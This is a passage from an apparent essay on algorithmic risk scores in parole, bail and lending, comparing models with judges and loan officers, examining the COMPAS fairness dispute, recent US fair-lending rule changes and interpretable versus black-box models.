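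| Language models | The reason the model gives, which may leave out race | Whether a different name would have changed the answer |

Explanations are most useful for finding proxies, because a reader who learns that a bank uses postcode knows what to investigate. But a complex model can infer race from twenty facts that each look harmless. Barr said the risks grow when a bank can't understand how its data inform credit decisions (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). Understanding this helps, but the bank still won't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

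In its answer to a congressional request for information, the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination, calls for both a consumer's right to an explanation and required testing of AI systems (NFHA, 2026). The two remedies help different people. An explanation could help Reed correct a false entry in the file, but Reed can't find out from prison how many offences the police missed in another part of the city. The state has to investigate that before it lets the model block anyone's release.

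## Comparing the algorithm with the people it would replace

A score built on imperfect records might still predict better than a judge or a loan officer. This is the main argument for delegating decisions to algorithms, and researchers have tested it in bail, parole and lending. The algorithms predicted better in most of these comparisons, but the best-designed test involved car loans, where much less is at stake than in decisions about prisoner release.

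### What the accuracy figures mean for 100 people

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, 30 would commit another crime if released, and a court jails the 30 with the highest scores. A perfect tool would identify all 30 future offenders, and drawing lots would identify about 9. If the scores follow a bell curve among both offenders and non-offenders, a tool with an AUC of 0.64 would identify about 13 and one with 0.73 about 16. Even with the better tool, the court would jail about 14 people who would not have committed another crime and release about 14 who would.

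Sentencing tools vary more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a range of 0.57 to 0.75 for studies with more than 500 people. With smaller studies included, it runs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. An older analysis of 68 studies in 13 countries found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

The higher figures for violence are less reassuring than they look, because violence is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows that a tool's high-risk flags become less reliable as the outcome becomes less common, even if its AUC stays at 0.70. If half of all defendants would have the outcome, about 70 of every 100 people the tool flags as high risk would have it. That number drops to about 25 if 10 percent of defendants would have the outcome, and to about 10 if 3 percent would.

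Real scores have the same problem. According to *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020), 32 percent of people with the Public Safety Assessment's top score for failure to appear missed court. A judge who jailed everyone with that score would jail about two people who would have turned up for every one who would have missed court.

Newer models sometimes do better. *Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour* reports an AUC of 0.85, which would mean identifying about 20 of the 30 future offenders in the example. But the model's training data came from teenagers in a single therapy trial, so it may do worse on adult prisoners with different kinds of records.

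None of this shows that people predict better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a rule using only two factors best matched the choices of three-quarters of the participants. In older research, judges said they considered many things when setting bail, but in fact they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

### Untrained people against COMPAS

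In 2018 the Dartmouth researchers Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people with no legal training could predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes their experiment, in which 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The descriptions gave sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Nearly half the defendants did reoffend, so predicting that nobody would have been right slightly more than half the time.

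Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and number of earlier convictions was as accurate as COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the research in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It objected that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described the risk model as using 137 inputs, when most of those measure a person's needs and don't affect the risk score. This correction is fair, but it doesn't explain why a court should buy COMPAS if a formula with two inputs is as accurate.

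Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a few relevant facts and learned after every guess whether it was right. A judge sees a much messier file and may never learn whether a decision was right. The researchers changed these conditions and repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of cases.

With the original cases and immediate feedback, people were right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent, nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid's. But in the other three sets of cases, the algorithms were more accurate than people. The gap was largest when participants received no feedback and had to predict arrests for violent crime, which only 11 percent of the defendants had. There, people were right 60 percent of the time and COMPAS 89 percent.

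That gap is less impressive than it sounds, since calling everyone safe would have matched COMPAS's accuracy of 89 percent. The participants did badly because, unlike COMPAS, they greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were.

The rankings provide better evidence for algorithms. Some participants received ten more facts about each person, such as details about work and drinking. In one set of cases, 9 percent of the people later went back to prison, and the half whom participants rated as riskiest included 58 percent of them. A random half would have included about 50 percent. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R, a widely used risk tool, included 74 percent, and the half rated riskiest by the researchers' own formula included 80 percent. The formula ranked people better with the additional facts, while the participants improved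 little or not at all.

These participants were not judges, and a judge might use the additional facts better. To find out, researchers have to study decisions in real courts.

### Bail in New York

New York City is a good place to compare judges with an algorithm because its judges have a fairly narrow task. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that judges there base release on whether they expect the defendant to miss court. Punishment should play no part, so a decision to jail someone is mostly a prediction that they will miss court.

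Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on these cases. Because jailed defendants' outcomes were missing, they used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Suppose lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and strict judges release 800 of a similar 1,000. The model can pick 100 of the lenient judges' 900 to jail, and the researchers can compare the remaining 800 with the 800 whom the strict judges released. Everyone in both groups was released, so their outcomes are known. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried several assumptions about their outcomes.

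Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent with no increase in jailing, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures mainly means missing a court date, so the first figure does not mean that robberies would fall by a quarter.

Kleinberg's team also found where the judges went wrong. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from every level of risk, not just the next-riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were likely to release a high-risk defendant arrested for a minor offense.

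A model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges themselves. It applies their usual habits the same way every day. Many of the judges' mistakes seem to have come from inconsistency, which a fixed formula would remove even if it had no information the judges lacked.

Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same data and estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Replacing the judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes clearly improved the results. The benefit of replacing all their decisions was less certain because it depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct. This is much stronger evidence for delegating some bail decisions than for delegating all of them.

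The tools that courts use may also be worse than the models in these simulations. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges who decided alone with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment. The tool made more mistakes than the judges, and more often recommended cash bail for people who would not have reoffended. Kleinberg's model learned from local cases, whereas the Public Safety Assessment applies the same nine-item points table everywhere. A court considering a points table therefore can't rely on the success of Kleinberg's model in New York.

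### Parole boards in New York and Pennsylvania

Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, asked how well the New York parole board chose whom to release. They combined several statistical models to predict arrests within three years, using 91 facts about each of 4,168 men released on parole between 2012 and 2015. The AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and about 0.72 for a violent felony arrest. The predicted risks for men the board had refused were similar to those for the men it had released.

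The board was releasing about 20 percent of the men who came before it. At the rates for 2015, it would release 200 of every 1,000 men, and police would rearrest 66 of those 200 within three years. If the board instead released the 200 with the lowest predicted risk, police would rearrest about 20.

That estimate assumes that the model is right about men whom the board refused. Laqueur and Copus tested this on 6,784 men who were refused parole but later left prison when their sentences ran out. The model accurately predicted how many would be arrested for any offense, but it underestimated violent felony arrests, predicting 9 percent when the actual figure was 11.7 percent. The researchers also looked at 2017, when the board's release rate rose to 31 percent, perhaps because of press criticism and new members. Of the men released that year, 17.6 percent were arrested within a year, compared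 with a predicted 15 percent. If the additional releases caused the whole gap, the additional men were about 50 percent riskier than the model predicted.

Repeat hearings provided another check. If the board had refused men because of something alarming that the data left out, those men should have done worse than predicted at their next hearing. Instead, 24 percent of them got parole, slightly more than the 20 percent the model predicted from their first hearings.

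To be cautious, the researchers then assumed that every refused man was twice as risky as predicted. Releasing the 200 safest men would still have led to about 34 rearrests instead of 66. The hidden difference between the two groups would have to be very large for the board's record to match the algorithm's.

Laqueur and Copus also estimate that the board could have released 80 percent of the men without raising the arrest rate, or 49 percent on the cautious assumption. The arrest rate is the share of released men whom police arrest, so the number of arrests would still go up. Out of 1,000 cases, releasing 800 men instead of 200 at a 33 percent arrest rate would mean 264 rearrests within three years instead of 66. A state might accept that to free 600 more people, especially since many of them will get out eventually, but there would be more crime in the meantime.

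The comparison with releasing everyone is perhaps the most damaging to the board. Men released between 2012 and 2015 had an average violent felony arrest rate of 6.9 percent. The model predicts that the rate would have been 8 percent if the board had released every man who came before it. The board therefore chose men who were only slightly safer than the whole group.

Pennsylvania went further and gave a model's forecasts to its parole board. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) describes a random forest that predicted whether each prisoner would have no new arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or one for a violent crime. Board members saw the forecast with a rating of its reliability, and could ignore it.

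In the second half of 2012, only some forecasts were ready in time for the hearing, which created something close to a random experiment. Among prisoners up for parole for the first time, the board released 62 percent without forecasts and 58 percent with them. It also favoured similar kinds of prisoners either way, partly because its older tools already used much of the same information.

Berk then compared 10,381 first-time parolees released before and after the forecasts became widely available, allowing for a gradual trend over time. The odds of a nonviolent arrest, relative to no arrest, fell by 19%, and the odds of a violent arrest fell by 34%. At the rates just before the change, this is equivalent to violent arrests falling from about 33 to 23 per 1,000 parolees, and nonviolent arrests from about 314 to 273.

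Those reductions are worthwhile, but the forecasts may not have caused all of them. Staff spent a lot of time explaining the forecasts to the board, and Berk suggests that these discussions may have led members to look more closely at prisoners who did not fit the usual picture of a violent offender. Anything else that changed in Pennsylvania at about the same time would also affect the comparison. And because the board could ignore the forecasts, the study can't show what would happen if the board had to obey them, as Reed's board does.

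### Loan officers against software

The cleanest comparison comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned each application to a human or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. For every 100 defaults among the human underwriters' loans, there would be about 93 among the same number of the algorithm's loans.

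Underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier or more complicated, the underwriters did worse, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly steady. The gap was also wider at cut-offs where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. For example, an underwriter who wants to please a car dealer may find a reason to approve a doubtful loan.

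The lender gave its human underwriters guidelines on how to weigh facts such as income and credit score, so they did not rely on intuition alone. Some of the algorithm's advantage may therefore come from using the same facts in more detail. The difference might be smaller or larger at a lender whose underwriters have more experience or more freedom.

Borrowers did not necessarily share the gains. In the 2020 version of the paper, Jansen and colleagues note that the algorithm's loans also carried higher interest rates. Part of the extra profit may have come from charging borrowers more, so the higher profit doesn't show that the algorithm treated applicants better.

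Other comparisons are less direct. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) examines a website where ordinary people lend to strangers, and finds that loans chosen by a model earned better returns than loans chosen by the crowd, whatever the total amount invested. But the researchers had no forecasts from the crowd, so they assumed that it saw more risk in loans with higher interest rates. They also could only compare loans that someone had already funded.

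Loan officers seem to be most useful when they know something the model does not. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. Officers added more to profits when they collected and used more "soft" information, which doesn't fit easily into a database, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

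Lenders can also feed soft information to a model, though some of it may be lost before the model reads it. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) compares models that read people's written loan assessments with models that read versions refined by ChatGPT. The refined versions appear to have been less useful for spotting the riskiest borrowers, possibly because ChatGPT softened the warnings and added favourable points.

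In a paper on automated lending, Khoei cites research suggesting that automation can widen access to credit without raising defaults, then asks why many lenders still rely mainly on people. One plausible reason is that models learn from past data. A model fitted to several years of steady employment could be badly wrong when a pandemic closes half the businesses in a city, while a loan officer can learn of the closures from the news and take them into account. Experiments run in economically stable years would not reveal this weakness.

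### Why lenders can test a model more easily

A lender can compare a model with its staff by sending half its applications to each and measuring the profit. It doesn't need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, because a refused loan earns nothing and loses nothing. A state comparing a model with a parole board has to consider how prisoners who were denied release would have behaved, because it has to count the harmless people each would keep in prison.

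Lenders can also run experiments more easily than prisons can. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a trial with a credit-scoring company that added a slider to its software so that lenders could adjust the machine's score. A randomly chosen half of the lenders got the slider, and the researchers compared them with the other half. Officials, and perhaps a court, would have to agree to a similar trial in prisons before anyone's release could depend on random assignment.

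Sample size is another obstacle. Jansen and colleagues had 140,000 loan applications, but parole provides far fewer cases. To test whether a model could reduce violent rearrests among parolees from 6 percent to 5 percent, New York would need about 8,100 released prisoners in each group by the usual statistical standards. At the release rate Laqueur and Copus observed, collecting that many would take more than 15 years, plus three years to follow the last of them. By then the state would probably have changed its laws, its police practices and the model.

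The evidence is weakest where a mistake does the most harm. A state could improve it by running a model for several years without using it in decisions, recording its forecasts before each hearing and publishing how they turned out. But this still wouldn't show directly what the people kept in prison would have done if released.

### What a forecast leaves out

Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether to release a prisoner. Laqueur and Copus found that about 1 percent of New York parolees serving time for second-degree murder were arrested for a violent felony after release, compared with almost 12 percent of those serving time for third-degree burglary. If the parole board had cared only about danger and judged it accurately, it would have released many more of the murderers and fewer of the burglars. The data can't show whether the board misjudged the risk, feared a scandal or believed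 that a murderer deserves a longer punishment.

People disagree about whether a parole board should consider what a prisoner deserves. One view is that the judge dealt with punishment by setting a minimum sentence, so once a prisoner has served it, only danger can justify keeping them inside. But a sentence of 15 years to life can also be read as leaving someone to decide later how much punishment is enough. New York's legislature moved towards the first view in 2011, when it told the board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, though the board may still consider other things. If the board may properly refuse parole because a prisoner deserves more punishment, then refusing to release a low-risk murderer on that ground is not a forecasting error, and the figures from Laqueur and Copus partly measure the effect of the law's other aims.

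If prisoners who show remorse reoffend less often, then remorse is evidence about risk, and a model that leaves it out will be less accurate. But many people think remorse should count in a prisoner's favour even if it doesn't predict reoffending. Adding a remorse rating to the model would satisfy only those who care about remorse as evidence, and it would give every prisoner a reason to appear remorseful.

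A model can use Reed's completed courses to predict whether Reed will reoffend, but the prediction does not show which course, treatment or housing plan would reduce the risk of that. A board that wants to rehabilitate prisoners needs that information too, and a more accurate score would not provide it.

A forecast also doesn't show what another year in prison would achieve. Suppose two prisoners each have a 40 percent chance of reoffending if released today. One could finish a drug treatment programme this year and cut the risk to 20 percent, while the other would lose a job offer and come out with a risk of 50 percent. Refusing parole would keep both from committing crimes outside for a year, but only the first would be less likely to reoffend afterwards. Laqueur and Copus note that researchers are unsure whether more time inside affects reoffending, and that some evidence suggests it increases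 it. In their own data, each additional year between a man's last hearing and his release was associated with a 5 percent higher overall arrest rate, though this could be because riskier men stayed in longer.

Lending raises fewer of these problems. Ellis doesn't have to deserve a car loan or show remorse for an old debt, so a forecast of repayment covers most of what the bank needs to know. But the bank's decision can affect the outcome too. On a five-year loan of $12,000, Ellis would pay about $243 a month at 8 percent interest and $279 at 14 percent. Someone who could manage $243 a month might miss payments at $279, so the 13 percent chance of default depends partly on what the bank charges. Ellis might be less likely to default at a lower rate, but the bank would earn less from the loan and could afford fewer defaults.

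## Checking who bears the errors

A risk score can make fewer mistakes than a parole board, yet most of those mistakes can still harm one group. An auditor can check for this by counting each kind of mistake separately for each group. The counting is easy, but people who agree on the counts can still disagree about whether the tool is fair, which is roughly what happened with COMPAS, Equivant's risk tool.

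### ProPublica's case against COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two petty crimes in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped both when a woman ran after them. Police arrested Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, for shoplifting $86 worth of tools. Prater had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden had only juvenile misdemeanors on her record. COMPAS scored Borden's risk of reoffending at 8 out of 10 and Prater's at 3. Two years later, Borden had faced no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

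Any tool of modest accuracy will produce some pairs like this. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* provides stronger evidence. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County and matched them with later arrests. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to hold before trial. The reporters counted a score of 5 or more, which the company calls medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

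| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-risk label, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk label, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk label, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk label, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk labels that proved right | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk label, out of all who did not reoffend. For black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders who had a low-risk label, and it was much higher for white defendants. At least by these two measures, COMPAS tended to overestimate the danger from black defendants and underestimate it from white defendants.

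### The company's reply and later critiques

Northpointe, as Equivant was then called, disputed the analysis. Its researchers argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone who receives it. The last row of the table supports them, since higher-risk labels were right about equally often for both groups. ProPublica also found that COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each group. A score's meaning matters to a judge because if a 7 meant a 60 percent risk for white defendants and a 40 percent risk for black ones, a judge who applied one threshold to both would jail black defendants who were less dangerous than white defendants the judge released.

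Some of the figures were wrong, but correcting them vindicates neither side. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept reoffenders with less than two years of follow-up but dropped everyone else with so short a record. This raised the overall rearrest rate to 45 percent, when it should have been about 36 percent. The error barely affects the false positive and miss rates, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from those who did. But it inflates the share of labels that proved right. If ProPublica overcounted reoffenders to the same extent in every cell, the true shares were nearer 54 percent for black defendants and 50 percent for white ones. The labels were still about equally reliable for both groups, but they were wrong about half the time, which makes them a poor reason to jail anybody.

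ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later conduct. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* challenges this claim, using a partial reconstruction of the secret formula from public data. The score seems to change with age along a curve, but ProPublica's statistical model used only three age brackets, so it treated a 26-year-old like a 44-year-old. Once the researchers allowed for the curve, COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. This weakens the suggestion that the formula itself penalises black defendants, but it doesn't change the false positive rates of 45 and 23 percent, which come from simple counts. The paper also suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, and defendants can hardly detect such errors while the formula is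 secret.

### Why a tool cannot satisfy both sides

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two sides were asking for things that no realistic tool could deliver together. The proof needs only the definitions. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of high-risk labels that prove right, and *m* the miss rate. Then, for 1,000 people:

1. 1,000*p* of them reoffend, and the tool gives a high-risk label to 1,000*p*(1 − *m*) of those.
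2. For every correct label there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, so the tool wrongly labels 1,000*p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)/*v* people.
3. The number who don't reoffend is 1,000(1 − *p*). Dividing the wrong labels by this number gives

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60 percent of the people it labels high-risk reoffend, and it misses 40 percent of reoffenders. If half of the first group reoffend, the tool correctly labels 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly labels 200 other people, or 40 percent of the 500 who don't reoffend. If 30 percent of the second group reoffend, it correctly labels 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly labels 120 other people, or about 17 percent of the 700 who don't reoffend. The tool is equally reliable in both groups by the company's standard, but people who don't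 reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk if they are in the first group.

In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. If COMPAS had had the same miss rate and the same share of correct labels for black defendants as for white ones, the false positive rate for black defendants would still have been 38 percent. Most of the gap therefore follows from the difference in base rates. (These are rates of rearrest, so heavier policing of black neighbourhoods could have created part of the difference.)

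The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. Otherwise officials must let at least one of the measures differ between the groups. In the example, they could bring both false positive rates to 40 percent by labelling another 160 harmless people from the safer group high-risk, but this wouldn't help anyone in the riskier group. Or they could set a higher threshold for the riskier group, which would spare some harmless people but also release more reoffenders. If the groups were races, a court would then jail one person and release another with the same estimated risk because of their race, and American judges would almost certainly strike that down.

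### Which errors should count

One measure is useful to a judge, who sees the label and wants to know how often such labels are right. The other is useful to a defendant who would stay out of trouble and wants to know the chance of getting a higher-risk label anyway.

A gap in false positive rates doesn't prove that the tool is at fault. Suppose everyone has either a 60 percent or a 20 percent chance of reoffending, and a tool always identifies which correctly and labels the people with the higher chance high risk. In a group of 1,000 where half have the higher chance, 200 of the 600 people who don't reoffend (33 percent) will have been labeled high risk. In a group where only a quarter do, it will be 100 of 700 (14 percent). This gap is much like the one in Broward County, even though the tool gave everyone the right probability and used the same threshold for both groups.

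The false positive rate can also improve for a terrible reason, which is that police arrest more harmless people. If police in Broward County had arrested about 1,640 more harmless black people who all received low scores, the rate for black defendants would have dropped from 45 to 23 percent without helping any of the 805 people who were wrongly labeled.

Scores that are equally reliable for every group don't prove that a lender is fair. Suppose half the applicants from the north of a city have a 6 percent chance of default and half have an 18 percent chance. A bank that looks only at postcode will score them all at 12 percent, and if it refuses anyone above 10 percent, it will refuse them all. The scores are calibrated, because about 12 percent of these applicants would default. Yet the bank could have identified the lower-risk half by checking incomes, and a bank that wanted to exclude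 black applicants from the north could leave incomes out on purpose.

It seems best, then, to treat a gap as a reason to investigate, and to ask what the label does to the people who get it. If it brings only text messages about court dates, harmless people lose little. If it keeps them in a cell, as Reed's does, officials should first consider a higher threshold for everybody. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, the false positive rate was 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white ones. The higher threshold raised the ratio between the two groups' rates from two to three, but far fewer harmless people of either race were labeled high risk. A court that used it would also release more people who go on to reoffend.

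### Approval gaps in credit models

In lending, a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a lender seldom learns who they were. Auditors therefore often start with approval rates, dividing the disadvantaged group's rate by everyone else's to get the disparate-impact ratio. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and American employment regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

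*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compares models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted within a year. None of the models used sensitive traits as inputs. An interpretable logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and approved applicants from the disadvantaged group at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. If the lender approved 80 of every 100 other applicants, it would approve about 54 of every 100 from the disadvantaged group. Among applicants who would repay, the disadvantaged group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but it lowered the ratio to 0.58, or about 46 approvals instead of 54.

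Alcarva then tried to narrow the gap. Reweighing, which changes how much each past case counts in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 but lowered AUC by 1.1 points, so the model ranked about one more pair of applicants in a hundred wrongly. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the prediction is right. It produced a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, both better than the plain logistic regression's.

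The drawbacks of these improvements are small, but AUC may not capture all of them. Suppose 150 of 200 past borrowers from the disadvantaged group repaid, compared with 700 of 800 others. Overall, 85 percent repaid, so if repayment didn't depend on group, 170 of the 200 would have repaid. Reweighing therefore counts each of the 150 who repaid as 170/150, or about 1.13, borrowers and each of the 50 who defaulted as 30/50, or 0.6. It adjusts the other group in the opposite direction. The model then learns from data in which both groups repay equally often. If the original difference was real and persists, the model will underestimate defaults in the disadvantaged group, so a lender would need to check calibration before using its old threshold.

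### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can also look for a fairer model without changing the training data to favour anyone, because many models predict about equally well but approve different people. Even two neural networks that start training from different random numbers can give different results for thousands of applicants.

Analysts start with the model the lender would otherwise use, then test variants with different inputs and settings, much as an auditor tests a single suspicious input. Imagine that a bank ends up with four models:

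| Model | AUC | Approvals, majority | Approvals, minority | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, the original | 0.790 | 80% | 46% | 0.58 |
| B | 0.788 | 78% | 58% | 0.74 |
| C | 0.770 | 76% | 65% | 0.86 |
| D | 0.765 | 75% | 55% | 0.73 |

The bank can discard D, because B is more accurate and has a smaller gap. It would struggle to defend A, since B is almost as accurate and approves 12 more minority applicants in every hundred. Choosing between B and C is harder, because C's extra approvals come with a real loss of accuracy.

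When analysts search hundreds of variants, the one with the narrowest approval gap may have done well by chance, so they should test it on applicants outside the original sample. The extra approvals may also be bad loans, which would leave the new borrowers with defaults on their records. Checking the approval gap among people who repaid, as well as the overall gap, helps detect this.

### Where American law now stands

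Until 2026, federal rules gave every lender a reason to run such a search. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and from 1977 the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that the test included a step about less discriminatory alternatives. If a neutral policy disproportionately hurt a protected group, the lender had to show a legitimate business need, and it could still lose if another policy would have met that need with less harm. A lender that kept model A when model B was available would therefore have taken a legal risk.

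In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to abolish the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the rule as proposed and published it on April 22 as *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective July 21. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

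The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the credit statute. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, and the bureau finds no such wording in this one. The older rule relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, one of which said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The bureau also worried that lenders afraid of liability would start taking race into account or avoid new methods whose effects they couldn't predict. Opponents answered that the effects test matters more as lending models become more complex.

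The opponents have a good point about complex models. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* forbids lenders to design or apply a neutral criterion as a proxy intended to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. A loan officer who picks a postcode to keep black applicants out breaks that rule. But a neural network may infer race from other facts without anyone intending it to.

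A borrower's remaining protection depends on the type of loan. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2015. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to delete its regulations on such claims, although Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) notes that the department did not call the claims invalid. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car loans, according to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). If the bank's model rejected people like Ellis unusually often without anyone intending it, the bureau would no longer object.

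Courts may yet disagree with the bureau, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers disparate impact. NFHA and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington in May. Two of them are businesses, the statistical consultancy BLDS and the software company SolasAI (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Boston on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

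State laws also remain in force, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. Lenders are fighting some of these laws. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's complaint that the state pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. That objection is strongest when a lender sets a separate threshold for each race. It is weaker when a bank picks model B, because B ignores race and applies one threshold to everyone, and the bank used race only to compare the results. Judges could still object that the bank chose B because of its racial effects.

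Reed has less to rely on than either a mortgage applicant or Ellis. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has held that unequal effects alone don't violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. To win on that ground, Reed would have to show that the state meant to discriminate. A false positive rate twice as high for one race would not be enough.

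## Choosing between a readable model and an explained black box

A parole board or bank that wants to tell people how it scored them can use an interpretable model, which a person can read and recompute, like the points table of the Public Safety Assessment. Or it can keep a black box, such as the random forest that blocks Reed's parole, and run another program afterwards to explain each result. Researchers call this post-hoc explanation, and the explanations it gives may be false. An interpretable model may predict less accurately than a black box, though the loss seems very small for crime and is sometimes larger for loan default.

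### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that if an explanation matched a black box in every case, an institution could use the explanation as its model and discard the black box. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for somebody. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about one prisoner in ten, and a prisoner can't tell whether the explanation he receives is wrong.

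An explanation can also match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model made them. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. A program that imitates the model might match its predictions fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest for black defendants. The explanation would then be that the model rated a defendant high risk because he is black, although the model never used his race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake about COMPAS.

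Readable models also make it easier to account for facts outside the file. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge with a points table can see what it omits and has a scale for adjusting the score, which a black box doesn't provide. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a table that adds four points for past drug arrests, where officials could choose to subtract three points for drug treatment.

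Rudin also warns about typing errors. COMPAS involves more than 130 items, and if staff enter 1 percent of them wrongly, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error in their file. Equivant says most items don't affect the risk score. But if only ten did, the chance of a relevant error would be about 10 percent, which is still high for a decision about jail.

Rudin argues that accuracy doesn't necessarily require a black box, because limited data usually allow many models to fit about equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Finding one can also take much more computing and expertise than fitting a black box.

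CORELS, a program that Rudin helped to develop, searches for short lists of rules. It minimises the share of mistakes plus a penalty for each rule, so with a penalty of 0.01 it adds a rule only if that cuts mistakes by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data it found this list in under a minute:

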